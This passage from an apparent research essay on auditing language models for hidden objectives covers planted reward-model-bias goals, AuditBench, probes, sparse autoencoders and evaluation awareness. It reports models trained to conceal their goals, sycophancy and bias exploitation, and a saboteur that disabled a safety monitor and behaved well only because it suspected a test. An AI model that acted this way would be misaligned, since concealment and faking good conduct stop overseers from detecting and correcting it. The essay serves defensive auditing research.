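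A separate mechanism, which Steele and colleagues call a router, selects the answer when the question comes. To find it, they copied activations from a sentence about someone's belief about a different object with a different colour. The model always switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was. If the copied activations had carried a colour, the model should have answered with the other object's colour. Another router switched answers from belief to reality, and each router did little to produce the other's switch. Removing the belief router from an OLMo model cut its accuracy on questions about belief from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router cut accuracy on questions about reality from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

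Researchers can therefore remove either a character's beliefs or the model's own view of the facts without removing the other, although both use the same store. Someone who only edited the store would find no separation. The experiments used short, simple sentences and models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so larger models may work differently.

Models might handle a character's wants in the same way, but this is an open question. Given "Anna wants the cup to be blue", a model might put "blue" in the same store and use a third router for questions about wants. If so, a probe on the store could not distinguish Anna's wants from her beliefs, and changing the store's content might change either. The Assistant's values might still work differently, because the model learns them throughout training rather than reading them in the previous sentence.

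Suppose Anna wants the blue cup and believes it is in the left-hand cupboard, but it is really in the right-hand one, and a red cup is in the drawer. Asking the model what she will do is a better test than asking what colour she wants, which would only test whether it can report a want. The model should predict that she will open the left-hand cupboard. If researchers could change only her want, from the blue cup to the red one, the model should predict that she will open the drawer but still answer that she believes the blue cup is on the left. If they could instead change only her belief, it should predict that she will open the right-hand cupboard, still looking for the blue cup.

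## Searching a model for a hidden objective

The experimenter who asks a model about Anna knows what Anna wants because the experimenter wrote it into the prompt. But auditors, who check a finished model for goals its developers didn't intend, don't know which goal to look for, and training may have taught the model to deny having such a goal.

Researchers practise on models that have deliberately been given a hidden goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained such a model and challenged four teams to find its goal. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the teams succeeded. But Marks and colleagues had also taught the model a great deal about the subject of its goal, so a tool for searching the model could find that knowledge and miss the goal.

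### First the knowledge, then the goal

The planted goal was to get high scores from reward models. The researchers made up 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to health advice that tells people to see a doctor.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B in three stages. They first trained it on invented documents describing the biases, which gave it the knowledge. They then trained it to prefer whichever of two answers exploited more biases, which was meant to give it the goal. The original experiment used example answers and reinforcement learning for this stage. Finally, they trained it to hide the goal when questioned. One of the invented biases is that reward models punish any admission that training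 has flaws, so hiding the goal is also a way of pursuing it.

A model that puts chocolate in every recipe may just have learned a habit. To check, the researchers left five biases out of the second stage, so the model was trained on documents describing them but not trained to exploit them. It exploited them more after the second stage than before, so it seems to have combined the information in the documents with a general tendency to do what reward models score highly. The result depends on the training method, though. When the researchers trained the model only on the better answers, without the worse ones for contrast, it exploited the five biases less than it had after training on the documents.

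In another test, the model read several news articles, one of which mentioned a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points. It then answered a question about a different article. A model whose objective is high scores should use bullet points more if the article attributes the preference to a reward model than if it attributes it to a mathematician. This is the cleaner test of the goal because the preference is the same in both cases and only who holds it changes. In the original model, a version of Claude Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama replication it grew only slightly and the confidence intervals largely overlapped, so the replication barely passed the test.

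### What interviews, data searches and features find

Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated interviewer to try to get a confession out of the model at each stage. They counted how often it mentioned reward model biases:

| Training so far | Knows about the biases | Trained to exploit them | Mentions them when questioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents only | Yes | No | Often |
| Documents and pairs of answers | Yes | Yes | Often |
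| All three stages | Yes | Yes | Almost never |

The interviews produced "confessions" from a model not yet trained to pursue the goal, but almost none from the model that pursued and hid it. The interviews measured knowledge of the biases and willingness to talk about them.

Auditors can also ask a model to write the user's next message, or to continue a passage about "the assistant" in the third person, in case the model hides the goal only when speaking as the assistant. In the original model, 1.2% of the user messages and 11.4% of the third-person passages revealed something about the biases. In the replication, both methods also worked on the documents-only model, but neither worked after the last stage.

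Searching the training data has the same limitation. An auditor enters a query and gets back documents with a similar meaning, and the results would be the same for the documents-only model as for the finished one. The search still helps because it suggests what to test. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that played the same game as the human teams, and reports that training-data search and tools for examining the network's internals were key to winning. The agent won 13% of the time, and 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many copies. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on others. In one example, the tools for examining a model's internals suggested that it recommended bottled water too often, but the agent could confirm this only by talking to the model.

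The internal tool that auditors of the planted goal used is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a very long list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j$$

Here $x$ is the model's activations at one word, $b$ is a constant, and each $d_j$ is a direction called a feature. The number $f_j(x)$ measures how active feature $j$ is, and nearly all of these numbers are zero for any one word. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most, so the name describes a topic.

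Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that was active where their finished model exploited a bias, for instance by adding needless decimals or recommending a film. The feature was also active where the training documents described the biases. In the original Llama, it had responded to technical subjects, including chemistry and machine learning. The researchers conclude that the model had linked its behaviour to the content of those documents.

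But the feature could mean "reward models will like this" or just "this is one of those biases". A model that had read the documents without adopting the goal might also recognise a pointless film recommendation as one of the biases. Researchers could test this by having the documents-only model read the same conversations. If the feature is active at the same words, it reflects recognition.

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, require more evidence than a feature's activity on a prompt. For example, the activity might match a difference in behaviour, or changing the feature might change the behaviour. They planted three objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand, in each of two models. Intervening on the features they found reduced the planted behaviour to zero in all six cases.

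This shows that the features matter, but removing the model's ability to represent the dessert brand would also stop it from promoting the brand. If the intervention removed only the goal, the model should still be able to answer questions about the brand.

Features and probes for deception are open to the same doubt. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that such probes can react to honest text that has a villainous character or high-stakes vocabulary. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), adjusting features labelled as deception did not stop models from lying strategically. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), however, the prompt used to build a probe explained 70.6% of the variation in how well it worked, while the training data explained only 2.5%. The paper takes this as a sign that probes can capture the intent to deceive and not just the subject matter.

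### AuditBench

AuditBench applies the auditing game to 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and opposing AI regulation. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, with documents that describe it or with conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained each model to conceal the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models in all.

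The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which made 16 attempts per model with each tool. An attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour. In the table, the three most successful tools used another model to write many varied prompts:

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
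| Completing a reply the auditor has begun | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they did help with one group of models that opposed AI regulation, where the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts with them and in 1 of 16 without. The features were related to AI governance and criticism of government. The agent then questioned the model about AI policy until it showed a bias against regulation, so here too the agent learned the topic from the features and the attitude from the conversation. With another model, which faked solutions to programming problems, the features were related to competitive programming, but the agent never worked out what was wrong.

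Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the model to conceal it. Having the model continue raw text succeeded 86.6% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, and 82.6% with the stronger. It helped much less with models trained on demonstrations. Averaged over all tools, success ranged from 51.3% for document-trained models with weak concealment to 22.2% for demonstration-trained models with strong concealment. Document-trained models were probably easier to expose because they had memorised a written description of the behaviour, which they could reproduce when continuing a text. If so, the best tools mainly recover descriptions, and they would do worse on a goal that a model had acquired without reading about it.

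Other comparisons with the original model are similarly biased towards subject matter. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that differences in activations on unrelated web text reveal the subject of a model's extra training. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the models' output probabilities instead, and identified more than a third of the biases planted in a model. Training on a narrow subject leaves unusually clear traces, so models with planted goals may be easier to audit than models whose goals emerged in ordinary training.

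### A control model with the knowledge but not the goal

To distinguish a goal from knowledge, auditors need a control model with all the suspect model's knowledge of the subject but not its goal. If a tool flags the goal in the control model, it is detecting only that knowledge.

The documents-only model is close to such a control, but training on documents can also change what a model does. In AuditBench, training on documents that described a model behaving in a certain way was enough to produce that behavior, and the documents-only Llama already exploited some biases. A better control would need further training on pairs of answers in which exploiting a bias never made an answer better. Researchers would then need to confirm that the control scores as well as the suspect on a quiz about the biases and exploits them no more than the original Llama does.

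AuditBench doesn't show whether the agent can distinguish a model that has a behaviour from one that only knows about it, because its baseline, the untrained Llama, has neither the knowledge nor the behaviour. It also scores the agent only on models with a hidden behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would falsely report one in a model that only knows about the subject. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against the untrained Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their supposed behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it and clearly more often than Qwen did. An auditor who reports the behaviour in one of the other six may have detected something the model knows about but seldom does.

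In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) gave the replicated model an "honest persona", a small set of extra weights that they switch on after the model has answered, to review the answer. The persona flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and cleared 95.3% of those that didn't. The original Llama, reviewing the same answers, flagged only 46.1% and cleared 98.3%. But the same objection applies here. The replicated model had been trained on text about the biases and the original Llama had not, so the persona may have done better because of that training.

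Dietz and colleagues tried to estimate how much such reviews depend on a model's access to its own reasoning. They trained Gemma to review either its own answers or Qwen's, then swapped the instructions behind the answers. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points for Gemma's own answers and by 4.5 for Qwen's. Gemma has no access to Qwen's reasoning, so they attribute the 4.7-point difference to Gemma's knowledge of its own. They describe the estimate as approximate.

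*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the right comparison. It tested two models that denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and the other as a lie. A probe trained mostly on simpler falsehoods, which contradict something earlier in a conversation, would score the lie above the honest denial 99.5% of the time. A probe that only recognised the topic couldn't do this, since both denials were about the same goal. Strictly, though, the probe detects that a model believes its own statement is false, which is a belief about itself. This reveals the goal only if the model is right about what its goal is. A full control would also require the honest model to know as much about the goal's subject as the lying one.

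*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a partially controlled audit by researchers at Anthropic. They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had inside knowledge of the company, trained three copies to sabotage Anthropic's work, and used the original and another harmless copy as controls. A human auditor, helped by an automated one, correctly sorted all five models within two hours. The auditor was more than 97% confident about each saboteur and gave each harmless model less than a 50% chance of being one. Without the human, the automated auditor exposed only one saboteur.

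This is good evidence that the audit detected sabotage, not just knowledge of the company. The control was incomplete because one saboteur had also been trained on documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic, and neither harmless model had been trained on anything similar. This flaw matters less here than for a sparse autoencoder, because the auditor relied largely on the models' behavior, such as disabling a safety monitor they had been asked to repair.

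### When a model thinks it is being tested

One of the saboteurs refused to release a model without authorisation. In its written reasoning, it considered that the request might be a test, and that refusing would build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good conduct.

Suppose a model would gain $b$, by its own standards, from misbehaving when nobody is testing it, and would lose $c$ by misbehaving in a test. If it puts the probability of a test at $q$, then by the same calculation as in the kidney disease example, it misbehaves only when

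$$q < \frac{b}{b+c}.$$

With $b = 1$ and $c = 9$, the model behaves well whenever $q$, its estimate of the chance of a test, is above 10%. A model with good values gains nothing from misbehaving, so it behaves well whatever $q$ is. Their behaviour can therefore distinguish them only when $q$ is below 10%. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) generalises this argument. It adds that behaviour within an evaluation also can't reveal whether a model acts differently there on purpose or only because its training didn't carry over to other settings.

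Researchers call a model's belief that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", and measure it in two main ways. The UK's AI Security Institute uses both in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). It counts how often a model spontaneously mentions being tested, and it separately prompts the model to distinguish evaluations from real use. Developers' reports include the first measure. For *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an automated auditor gave Beam chances to weaken controls on itself, while another language model read Beam's reasoning and answers for signs of awareness. Evaluation awareness can be serious enough to stop an assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

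A model can also suspect that it is being tested without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies this with a model that outputs a particular marker more often when it takes a situation for an evaluation. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced the marker's frequency to nearly zero. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate deployed models. Steering the model's activations was less effective than telling it directly.

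Weakening a model's belief that it is being evaluated sometimes makes its conduct worse. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes an Anthropic model from 2025 that almost never misbehaved in evaluations but often represented internally that it was being evaluated. When researchers suppressed the activations related to this belief, the model misbehaved more. This suggests that some of its good conduct depended on the belief, though the suppression could also have weakened something else, such as general caution. Comparing the effect with that of suppressing random directions would help to rule this out.

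In other cases, a model's belief that it is being tested makes no clear difference to its conduct. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, made an automated audit more realistic by giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code. The audit's average realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on the tasks didn't change significantly. Either the models' conduct didn't depend on the belief, or the audits were still artificial enough for the models to recognize them as tests.

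### An audit plan for one suspected value

Suppose auditors suspect that a model cares about high scores from automated graders, even when the user gets a worse answer. They ask it for a Caesar salad dressing and tell it about a grader that likes chocolate. The prompt gives the probability $p$ that the grader will score the answer and the number of points $g$ that chocolate would add. If the model cares about each point by an amount $w$, and about spoiling the dressing by an amount $h$, it should add chocolate when

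$$w\,p\,g > h.$$

If $w$ is zero, neither the probability nor the points should matter.

The auditors first vary the stakes, holding $p$ at 50% and offering 1, 10 or 100 points. In each condition they also ask the model how likely the grader is to score the answer, because stated probabilities can shift when payoffs change. Then they vary the belief, holding the prize at 10 points and setting $p$ to 0%, 10%, 50% or 90%. They also check whether a 10% chance of 50 points has the same effect as a 50% chance of 10, as it should if the model weighs points by their probability.

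A prompt that mentions points may sound like an instruction to earn them, so even a model without the hidden goal might respond. The control model, which was given the same documents about graders but doesn't have the goal, shows how large this effect is. The auditors therefore measure how much more the suspect responds than the control. Suppose raising the prize increases the suspect's use of chocolate from 20% to 30% and leaves the control's at 20%. The auditors would need about 540 answers per condition from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

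They repeat everything with several personas, such as the default assistant, a chef who despises critics and an AI from another company, because preferences may belong to the character the model is playing. They also vary whether the prompt says that people will examine the answer for misconduct. They have to vary this separately from $p$, because telling a model that a grader will score its answer may also make it suspect a test.

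| Result | Most likely meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Chocolate increases with both points and probability, more than in the control, under every persona | The model wants high scores, whichever character it plays |
| The same, but only as the default assistant | The goal belongs to the assistant character |
| Chocolate increases equally in the suspect and the control | Both models are following the prompt, and there is no sign of a hidden goal |
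| The suspect adds chocolate often, whatever the points and probability | The model has a habit or likes chocolate for some other reason |
| The stated probability rises with the points | The stakes are affecting the model's beliefs, so its choices can't yet be attributed to its values |
| The suspect adds chocolate only when told that nobody will check for misconduct | Its good conduct elsewhere depended on expecting scrutiny |
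| Neither model responds to points or probability | There is no sign of the goal at these stakes, though it may appear at higher ones |

The auditors can record activations throughout. A feature that is equally active in every condition probably represents graders or chocolate as a topic. A feature that rises with $p \times g$ in the suspect but not in the control is more likely to represent the goal. The auditors have separated the goal from the suspect's knowledge of the grader if removing this feature stops the suspect from adding chocolate for points, but the suspect can still explain what the grader rewards and how likely the grader is to score the answer.
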